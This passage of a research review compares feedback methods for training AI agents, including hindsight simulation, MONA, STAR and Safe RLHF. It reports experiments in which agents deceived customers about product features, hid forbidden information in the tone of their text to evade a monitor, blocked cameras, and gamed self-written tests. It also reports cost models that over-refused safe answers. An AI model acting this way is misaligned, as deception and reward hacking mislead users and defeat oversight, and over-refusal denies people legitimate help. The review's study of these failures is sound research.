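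A fixed rule determined true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer required a television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the details of a third, at $1,010, did not mention resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which scores 1. The $1,860 television would have scored 0.77.

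The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B in the shop, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. "Partial hindsight" means the customer learned only part of the outcome.

| Feedback | Algorithm | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

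A mean utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet nearly all of them were very satisfied. Utility fell steadily during training on immediate feedback while satisfaction rose. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern. Hindsight feedback reversed the decline, but a utility of 0.18 is only a little better than leaving the shop empty-handed. (The best possible average is below 1, because sometimes no option has the feature.)

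Training on shop conversations also affected answers on other subjects. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, Llama 3 8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight feedback. Hindsight feedback therefore helped on that test mainly by preventing a loss. On the TrustLLM tests, the model's average score for avoiding made-up statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight feedback.

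### Two ratings from the same people

Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on 200 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

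| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

One could not tell from the first ratings which chatbot was giving worse advice. First ratings from participants who talked to the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated significantly with their true utility, but those from participants who talked to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not (p = 0.47). People's forecasts were therefore informative only when the chatbot had given them reliable information. This is a problem for training on forecasts, because training on immediate feedback made the information unreliable.

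The study had only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants with the same scenario and chatbot reacted to much the same material. This makes the very small p-values (as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹) hard to trust, although the hindsight-trained chatbot performed consistently better across the scenarios. Nobody received a television or lived with it, and the hindsight consisted of learning whether a product had a feature. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that people change their rating when they discover that a chatbot has misled them, but not that a simulation would reveal slower consequences, such as a course that leads to no job.

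The training data also came from the simulated evaluator, so it matters whether the simulation resembled people. The researchers checked ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited. A model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about 6 per cent of such checks, and the majority's choice doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

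### Wrong simulations and missing outcomes

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do limited damage because they do not depend on what the chatbot says. They tested this by replacing the 70B simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

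The argument is sound for lies about a product but weaker for the choice of product, because the simulator's errors can be unrelated to the conversation but still related to the decision it leads to. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap dishwashers last ten years. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating their durability, but it does gain by steering customers towards them, because the simulated customers will be pleased. A simulator that read the conversation could cause worse trouble, since the chatbot's claims might distort its predictions too.

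A simulation can also be accurate but leave out something important. In one failure that the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model qualified, and she bought it. She found that its racks were adjustable and never heard about the cheaper model, so she had no reason to complain. Under the utility rule she still scored 0.81, losing 0.19 because she paid more than necessary.

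She needed to know what would have happened if she had chosen differently. A longer simulation would not have shown her this, because she could own the dishwasher for years without learning about the other one. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator all the information, and found that satisfaction and utility then rose together. In a shop, a list of every product's features can supply this information, but no such list exists for most decisions.

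Chance causes a different kind of error. In the gamble from the clip studies, an evaluator who sees only the loss may punish a good decision, as she might in a study of moral judgement. Averaging over many simulated outcomes should reduce this error, but it requires more simulations for each rating.

### MONA

The other proposal of January 2025, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), leaves prediction to the evaluator and stops the agent from planning beyond what the evaluator predicts. It uses the kind of approval feedback described earlier.

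Where an ordinary agent maximises its expected return, MONA keeps only the immediate reward, $r^{I}$, and replaces all the later rewards with the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, $r^{A}$. In state $s_i$, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a}\bigl(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\bigr).$$

Suppose the trainer now knows about the queue and checks the robot's trips on a corridor camera. The robot can use one step to move a screen in front of the camera and then push through the queue unseen. The trainer sees no use for the screen and expects the robot to take Route B afterwards.

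| First action | Best return on the recorded rewards | MONA: immediate reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on Route B | 6 | −1 + 7 = 6 |
| Starts on Route A | −5 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Moves the screen | −1 + 8 = 7 | −1 + 6 = 5 |

An ordinary agent learns to move the screen because a high recorded reward follows. A MONA agent starts on Route B instead, even if the trainer never notices or imagines the trick, as long as she sees no benefit in its first step. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired plan with at least two steps that depend on each other.

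They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to control the approval for that action, for instance by persuading the evaluator that the action will end well. The proof only covers what training encourages, so an agent could still hack over several steps by accident or because of habits it learned elsewhere.

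A MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval it receives always equals the return that the best possible policy would earn from then on. If the approval instead equals the return that a competent but imperfect expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because, at each step, it takes the action that the expert's forecast ranks highest, even where the expert would have acted differently. The proofs of both results assume accurate forecasts, as did the earlier theory of approval feedback.

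### Three tests of MONA

The two main experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same ratings for each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored each test from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. A trivial test could therefore score as high as a demanding one and be easier to write passing code for. Over ten training runs, ordinary agents learned to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. MONA agents earned less measured reward, but their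 code did better on tests the researchers had held back.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. Over five training runs, ordinary agents almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

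The ordinary agents had hidden nationality in the tone of the text they rewrote. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $355 more than she spent in a year, and the rewritten text described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the text became more doubtful. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect those of the MONA agents, which did about as well as any agent could without using nationality.

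The third test used Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with one of the blocks, it can push both in, which increases its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An ordinary agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to do this, while a MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

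The researchers also built an auction game but left it out of their main results. They expected ordinary agents to agree on who would win each round at a very low price. The agents sometimes tried this, even hiding their price limits in the size of their bids, but they settled on honest bidding with or without MONA, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

### Where the approval came from

No person supplied approval in any of these experiments. A language model scored the tests and the loan summaries, and in Camera Dropbox the approval was calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. The experiments assume that an evaluator can look ahead, so they provide no evidence that people can.

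The two language experiments hardly tested far-sighted approval from the language model either. The programming evaluator checked whether each test was correct, and the loan monitor looked for mentions of nationality. Neither had to forecast what the agent would do next. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality, yet ordinary agents still hid the nationality in the tone. The researchers suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiments are therefore good evidence that short-sighted training removes an incentive for hacking, but weak evidence that a person's forecasts could guide an agent through a long task.

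The Camera Dropbox experiment comes closer to testing this, because the researchers added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the fully myopic agent solved the task less reliably, but agents that planned a few steps ahead could compensate. Even with large errors, some planning horizon gave good performance without hacking. However, random errors tend to cancel out over many situations, whereas people often err in the same direction. For example, a trainer who always forgets about a queue she cannot see will approve of Route A every time.

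### The cost in capability

A MONA agent gives up plans that its evaluator does not understand, whether they are good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An evaluator who shared their first impression would have given the move low approval, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it.

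In the loan task, the measured drop in performance was the difference between using a forbidden clue and not using it, so the drop was intended. In the programming task, the MONA agents wrote better code by the researchers' standard. Neither result shows how much useful ability agents would lose under MONA in a task where the best plan is both legitimate and surprising. At the time, the researchers recommended against training current systems this way and suggested improving monitoring first. They developed the method mainly for future systems whose hacking people might not detect.

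A designer can soften the trade-off by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead and using approval to account for later consequences. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack its reward, but the relationship is not always smooth. In one small constructed example, planning one step ahead earns 91 and planning two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step looks attractive but leads to disaster.

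MONA's protection also depends on the size of a step. If one step is a whole conversation or a long program, an agent can do everything harmful within that step, and MONA offers no protection. The programming task already allowed such a shortcut, because the agent could have written code that listed the expected outputs of its tests. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the evaluator to judge each one accurately, and how small depends on how far ahead she can foresee consequences.

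### Foresight or hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result, rather than a direct rating of the rewritten application, as approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Myopic training did not prevent this because the approval now depended on the outcome, which looked good only because of the hack.

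This is the closest that either paper comes to a direct comparison, and it shows how the two methods' assumptions differ. Hindsight feedback relies on people recognising a bad outcome when they see one. In the shop they could, because a missing feature is obvious once someone points it out. In the loan task, the agent's decision was correct but the way it reached that decision was not, so an evaluator who saw only the result would have approved.

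| Situation | Hindsight simulation | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer contains a convincing lie | Helps if the simulated outcome exposes it | Does not help |
| An early step conceals later harm | May reward the concealment | Removes the incentive if the evaluator sees no value in the early step |
| The evaluator honestly misjudges a consequence | Corrects her if the simulator is right | Teaches the agent her mistake |
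| The agent finds a good plan she does not understand | Can reward it once the result is visible | Usually misses it |
| The important effect comes after the simulation ends | Misses it | Depends on whether she thinks of it |

The shop chatbot's false claim about the television and the wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues both fit the first row. Each involved a single answer or conversation that an evaluator found convincing, so shortening the agent's planning horizon would have changed little. Hindsight could help with the programs, because running the full set of tests reveals the errors. But a designer who has those tests can use them as the reward, without asking people to rate the programs. Hindsight is most useful when people can judge an outcome more easily than the action that led to it, but no formula can score the outcome.

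The delivery robot example shows why neither method replaces the other. If the robot falsely reports an empty corridor, the trainer would lower her rating after seeing a simulated trip with people in it, while a MONA robot would keep making the report because she approves of it. If the robot moves the screen first, a recording of the trip shows nothing wrong, so only MONA helps. The methods are difficult to combine because showing the trainer the outcome brings back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues instead suggest using MONA with tools that help people evaluate single steps. They argue that this would be safer for systems far more capable than people, but they have not tested it at that level.

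Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world task to reproduce MONA's original result and to study learned approval, in which a model predicts the approval instead of the designer calculating it from a policy that already behaves well. Any version that relied on people would need such a model, for the same reason that RLHF needs a reward model. With a learned model, however, an agent could gain approval by finding actions that the model overrates. Grid world experiments can reveal this problem, but testing whether people's own forecasts are good enough would require people to supply the approval.

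## Experiments with separate feedback on effectiveness and acceptability

Even a trainer who foresees every consequence can't rate effectiveness and acceptability separately if she can enter only one number. She may believe that pushing through a queue is the fastest way to the door and also that nobody should do it.

### A penalty and a filter

Suppose she takes 5 points off Route A because of the pushing. Its return falls from 8 to 3, below the 6 for Route B, so the robot goes round the queue. Then the queue grows, and the detour takes eight steps instead of four. Route B's return falls to 10 − 8 = 2, below the 3 for Route A, so the robot pushes again.

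| Steps on Route B | Return of Route B | Return of Route A after the penalty | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Route B | Route B |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Either | Route B |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | Route A | Route B |

A larger penalty only moves the turning point. With a penalty of 30, the robot pushes as soon as the detour takes more than 32 steps. A filter works differently, because it removes pushing from the robot's options before the robot compares returns. The length of the detour then makes no difference to whether it pushes. (If the detour takes more than ten steps, Route B has a negative return, and the robot would do better to stand still, provided that its trainer permits that.)

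The robot cannot apply a filter if it receives only one rating for both speed and acceptability, because that rating does not show which actions the trainer finds unacceptable.

### The STAR framework

Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, gave the trainer a second channel. Their framework, STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), extends TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings. They assume that the trainer has two functions in mind. The effectiveness function $H_e(s,a)$ gives a number for how well action $a$ serves the task in state $s$. The social function $H_s(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is permissible and 0 if it is not. The agent learns a model of each and then acts as follows:

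1. It predicts the effectiveness of every available action and selects the highest.
2. It passes that action to the social filter, which is its model of $H_s$.
3. If the model predicts that the action is permissible, the agent performs it.
4. If not, the agent selects the next most effective action and checks that one.

In a formula, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a:\ \hat H_s(s,a)=1}\hat H_e(s,a).$$

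The delivery robot would select Route A, reject it and take Route B. Its effectiveness model would still hold the score of 8 for Route A, so if the trainer later allowed that route when the corridor was empty, the robot wouldn't have to relearn that it is fast.

Like TAMER, STAR does not add up future ratings. Alkoby and colleagues assume that a person's effectiveness feedback already covers the long-term effects of an action.

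If the filter wrongly passes an action, the agent performs it and the trainer can object. If the filter wrongly rejects an action, the agent doesn't perform it, so the trainer, who comments only on what the agent has just done, has no chance to correct the mistake.

The framework also assumes that every action is either permissible or unacceptable, that every state offers at least one permissible action, and that the members of a team agree about their norms, although other teams may have different ones. Alkoby and colleagues leave out actions that cause real harm, which they think the law should forbid outright, and dilemmas in which people themselves cannot say what is right. They have in mind norms such as the driving habits of a particular city. Within this range, their idea of acceptability covers actions that are wrong even though they lead to a state the agent wants, as stealing a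 million dollars does for a thief. Many safety methods miss such actions because they often define an unsafe action as one that leads to a bad state.

### Multiagent Tetris

To test STAR, the researchers needed a task in which the most effective move could be unacceptable. They designed a version of Tetris in which two agents take turns placing coloured blocks. Both agents want to clear as many rows as possible, but each also likes some pairs of neighbouring colours and dislikes others. An agent's affinity for the board is the number of pairs it likes minus the number it dislikes, with pairs it feels strongly about counting double. For example, an agent that likes red next to blue and strongly dislikes blue next to green has an affinity of 6 − 16 = −10 for a board with six red-blue pairs and eight blue-green pairs.

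The researchers used two social codes. Under the global code, a move is unacceptable if it lowers the sum of the agents' affinities. Under the simple code, it is unacceptable if it harms any other agent. The table applies both codes to a move that adds a single pair, using the preferences from the experiment.

| New pair | Change for agent 1 | Change for agent 2 | Global code | Simple code, agent 1 moves | Simple code, agent 2 moves |
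|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-blue | +2 | +1 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Red-blue | −1 | +2 | Permissible | Permissible | Unacceptable |
| Red-green | +1 | −2 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Permissible |

Each code is stricter than the other in some cases. The simple code forbids causing agent 1 a small loss that brings agent 2 a larger gain, but it allows agent 2 to harm itself.

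Alkoby and colleagues compared four ways of using the feedback. In the parallel design, the agents received effectiveness and acceptability feedback on separate channels. In two other designs, they received only effectiveness feedback or only acceptability feedback. The blended design combined both kinds in one signal, which was positive if a move was effective or acceptable and negative if it was ineffective or unacceptable. A move that clears a row but breaks the code would therefore receive both positive and negative feedback, which could cancel out.

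| Design | Rows cleared | Permissible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness alone | Most | Few |
| Acceptability alone | Fewest | Most |
| Blended | Close to effectiveness alone | About as few as with effectiveness alone |
| Parallel | Close to the upper bound by the last three of ten games | Share rises as the agents learn |

The upper bound is the number of rows the agents could clear using only permissible moves. The researchers report these results in graphs and text, without significance tests.

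To keep the feedback consistent, the researchers did not have people press buttons during the games but used a "human proxy", a program that gave feedback according to a policy a person had taught beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can make good use of two separate signals when given both. It provides no evidence that a person can judge a move's effectiveness and count coloured pairs at the same time, or that she can do so without one judgement affecting the other.

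The comparison also changes two things at once, because the parallel agents had separate signals and a filter, while the blended agents had neither. To show how much the filter contributes, the experiment would have needed an agent that received both signals separately but turned unacceptability into a penalty.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test with real people, in which crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and the harmlessness of a language-model chatbot's answers separately. A data company recruited about 200 candidates, and 70 passed an entrance test that required 90 per cent agreement with the researchers' answers.

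The crowdworkers first labelled each answer, together with its question, as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then compared two answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is more harmless.

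The researchers trained two models on these judgements. The reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness comparisons by the Bradley-Terry method. The cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr),$$

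where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the more harmful answer above the less harmful one. The other two put harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Comparisons alone could not do this, because they leave a constant undetermined.

Ideally, the chatbot would be as helpful as possible while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

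$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C(y)]+d\le 0.$$

The number $d$ makes the limit stricter. In the first round of training, the average cost had to stay at or below 0, and in later rounds at or below −3. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda J_C$ from the expected reward, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. It alternates between improving the chatbot and updating the multiplier:

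$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C(\theta).$$

If the average cost is too high, the penalty gets heavier, and if the average is below the limit, it gets lighter.

This solves part of the delivery robot's problem, because no one has to guess the right penalty in advance. Suppose a trip with pushing has a cost of +1, a trip without it has a cost of −1, and $\lambda$ starts at 2.5, so that pushing is penalised by 5 points relative to not pushing. When the detour grows to eight steps, pushing gains the robot 8 − 2 = 6 points, which is more than the penalty, so it starts to push. The average cost then rises, and $\lambda$ rises with it. Once $\lambda$ passes 3, the penalty exceeds 6 points and the robot goes round the queue again.

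But the average cost is now −1, below the limit of 0, so the penalty shrinks and the robot starts pushing again. The best policy under this constraint is to push on half of all trips, which gives an average cost of 0 and an average return of 5, compared with 2 for a robot that never pushes. Setting $d$ to 0.8 cuts the share to one trip in ten, whereas a perfect filter would stop every push. If detours differ in length, the robot will use its permitted pushes where they save the most time.

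After three rounds, the share of answers to the researchers' test questions that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. On the scale used for chess ratings, the helpfulness score rose by about 364 points and the harmlessness score by about 238.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison.

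### One question or two

For a further comparison, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference for answers from the first round. Training on these preferences made the chatbot clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers also measured inter-rater agreement:

| What the crowdworkers judged | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
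| Safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The last column rescales the figures so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, assuming each judgement has two equally likely answers. Two questions produced more agreement than one, as one would expect if people who answer a single question weigh helpfulness against harm differently. Agreement was still modest, and the figures are reported without a margin of error.

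In spot checks, the crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers was at least 90 per cent with separate questions and below 80 per cent with a single one. Quality control guaranteed part of this seemingly clear difference, because the research team accepted a batch of separate labels only if agreement reached 90 per cent.

These results are the best evidence that people can give two judgements about the same behaviour, but they needed help to do so. In early discussions with the data company, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could have trouble with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions". They wrote two guides with examples, one on the categories of harm and one on the difference between helpful and harmless. The crowdworkers had passed a test and studied the distinction before applying it, which few people who rate a household robot would do.

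Higher agreement also doesn't show that the two judgements are independent. A crowdworker may find an offensive answer less helpful because it offends her, and if her colleagues react the same way, agreement goes up. To detect this, researchers could edit only the harmful part of an answer and check whether its helpfulness ratings change.

### Harmlessness and morality

A safety label has the form of acceptability feedback, since it records whether an answer is acceptable, regardless of how useful it is. The criteria are only partly moral. Some of the 14 categories cover cruelty to animals, abuse of children, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. But the list also includes sexually explicit material and controversial political topics, which many people would not regard as wrong in themselves.

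The larger gap is that morality includes duties to act, whereas harmlessness in this sense resembles a list of prohibitions. A refusal poses little risk in any of the categories, so it normally counts as safe. But if a user asks how to help a friend who has taken an overdose, refusing to answer could do serious harm. The helpfulness model would give the refusal a lower score, but only for being unhelpful.

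### Where harm begins

A method that limits cost needs an accurate boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost model in Safe RLHF sets this boundary poorly because it learns from comparisons. For example, five safe answers to a question form ten pairs, and in each pair the model has to give the less safe answer a higher cost. According to Pandit and colleagues, these ten comparisons outweigh the five safety labels and can push a safe answer's cost above zero, the boundary for acceptable answers.

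This argument is weaker against the formula that Dai and colleagues give, in which every pair contributes one comparison and both safety labels. Five safe answers then produce ten comparisons and 20 label terms. Costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 would also satisfy every comparison and every label. A trained model may still give safe answers positive costs, but the formula does not require it to.

Tests by Pandit's group suggest that the cost model of the Safe RLHF chatbot often rates safe answers as unsafe. The group generated answers to 1,000 questions with the chatbot, and its cost model rated only 94 of them as safe. A cost model that the group had trained on safety labels alone, without comparisons, rated 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of these. The Safe RLHF model had thus rated at least 620 answers as unsafe that experts considered safe. In one example, a novelist asks how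 a character could pick a lock. The chatbot answered that this is not realistic without a lockpick and recommended calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model rated this answer as unsafe, apparently because of the words it contained.

The older model's problem was rating safe answers as unsafe. When it rated an answer as safe, it was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the newer one. These results come from the developers of the competing method, who also chose most of the questions. The older model had classified about 86 per cent of answers correctly on the data of Dai and colleagues, so the change of questions and labelling rules may account for much of the gap. However, the newer model also did far better on XSTest, an independent set of 450 questions designed to detect models that react to alarming words.

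Pandit and colleagues also returned to a fixed penalty, but theirs applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough weight on this penalty keeps the violation small. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps the average cost within 0.1 of the limit, because a larger violation would be penalized by more than 10, which exceeds any possible gain in reward. The robot's penalty of 5 failed because it was smaller than the gain from pushing, and no fixed penalty would be large enough if detours could be arbitrarily long.

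The method's name overstates this result, because the limit still applies to the average rather than to each answer, and the researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment instead of using the one in the proof. People compared the new chatbot with Safe RLHF on 1,172 questions. With ties counted as half a win, the new chatbot won 59 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness. The difference was larger on 120 manipulative prompts, with 106 safe answers compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but this result relies on the same cost model that was used to train the new chatbot.

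### A test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. An average cost below the limit in a sample may be luck. Their method trains a chatbot under a deliberately strict version of the limit and then tests it on questions that it has not seen. If the test uses $m$ answers with mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the chatbot passes only if

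$$\bar C+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit, $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of passing an unsafe chatbot, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of small samples.

Suppose the mean cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 2, the limit is 0 and the acceptable risk is 10 per cent. With 400 answers, the left side is −0.2 + 0.13 = −0.07, so the chatbot passes. With 100 answers, it is −0.2 + 0.26 = 0.06, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot.

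In 30 trials with the acceptable risk at 10 per cent, the algorithm never returned a chatbot that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the promise but is only a weak test of it, since a method that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of no failures in 30 trials. In a single trial at each of five limits, the algorithm met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

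Chittepu and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes users will ask the same kinds of questions as in the test. The guarantee also assumes that the cost model measures harm correctly, but they trained that model on comparisons alone and dropped the terms for the safety labels. Comparisons show which of two answers is more harmful but not whether either is harmful, so nothing in the training data makes a cost of 0 the border between safe and unsafe. The test can establish with high confidence that the average cost is below a threshold, but not that the answers below that threshold are safe.

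### Learning from what people do

Labels are expensive, so some researchers have looked for a second signal that already exists. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve. If so, records of ordinary behaviour can serve as ethical feedback, even if the people recorded were not doing the agent's task.

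The method estimates how often people would choose each action in a given state, $P_H(a\mid s)$, and compares this with the agent's own probability, $P_Q(a\mid s)$. It then adds to the task reward

$$\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if } P_Q>P_H \text{ and } P_H \text{ is close to 0,}\\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q<P_H \text{ and } P_H \text{ is high,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from people's, and $c_n$ and $c_p$ are weights. The agent loses points for doing what people almost never do and gains points for doing what nearly everyone does. The bonus lets the method teach a duty to help, which a filter on forbidden acts cannot do.

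In one of three simulated tasks, a robot fetched milk from the far corner of a room with 16 babies in it, five of them crying. The task reward did not depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes were equally short. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the people in the data did. In a driving task, it hit far fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions with other cars. In another driving task, it picked up more stranded elderly people but earned slightly less task reward.

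Wu and Lin simulated the human behaviour in these data with random walks that followed ethical rules, in the milk task with a probability of 95 per cent. In the task with cats, the first priority was to avoid hurting the cats and the second was to avoid collisions with cars, an order that many drivers would reverse. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover rules that researchers put into the data, but they don't test whether ordinary behaviour contains good rules. Rare behaviour often isn't wrong, and common behaviour, such as speeding on motorways, can be.

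The penalty can also be too small. Suppose 1 per cent of people would push through the queue and the weight $c_n$ is 2. A robot that pushes 90 per cent of the time loses about 7.6 points for each push. If it pushes 5 per cent of the time, it loses only about 0.08, even though it still pushes five times as often as people do.

### Learning from a comic strip

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues took their second signal from text. *Goofus and Gallant* is an American children's comic about two boys, one who always misbehaves and one who always behaves well, so every description of their actions is a labelled example. A classifier trained on the comic had recognised good and bad behaviour with up to 90 per cent accuracy in the comic itself and 83 and 85 per cent in two other collections of text.

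Al Nahian and colleagues placed agents in three small worlds that they described in words. The classifier labels descriptions rather than actions, so 50 crowdworkers wrote the descriptions, three for each action. The researchers then tried three ways of combining the classifier's output with the task. Two multiplied the task reward by the output. The third, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the output to change how likely the agent was to choose each action.

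In the superhero world, the agent could stop a bank robbery quickly with violence or more slowly with persuasion. Without the classifier it learned the violent route, and with multiplied rewards it almost always took the peaceful one. In the post office world, an agent earned points for stamping forms and lost the chance to earn some points whenever it helped a customer. Multiplied rewards produced almost no helping. The researchers think the extra reward was too small to make up for the loss. A simpler reason may be that an act of kindness with a task reward of 0 still earns 0 after multiplication. With policy shaping, the agent helped much more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the best score observed.

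The classifier's ratings of individual actions were often strange. On average, it rated "annoy teammates" as more normal than abnormal (0.345 compared with 0.218) and walking south as more abnormal than normal (0.365 compared with 0.279). The wording of the descriptions also affected the agents' behaviour. In the superhero world, agents mostly behaved well with two of the three sets of descriptions, but with the third they mixed good and bad actions because the classifier had misclassified some of the phrases. A comic can easily provide examples of the manners of one society at one time, but it seems a poor guide to whether a robot may push someone.

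### Learning from reasons

All the signals so far indicate that something was wrong but not why. If the trainer marks the robot's step into the queue as unacceptable, she may object to the people in the way, the narrow corridor, the robot's speed or the time of day. If five facts are true of the situation, any combination of one or more could be the reason, so there are 31 possible rules, and the robot needs many more labels to find the right one.

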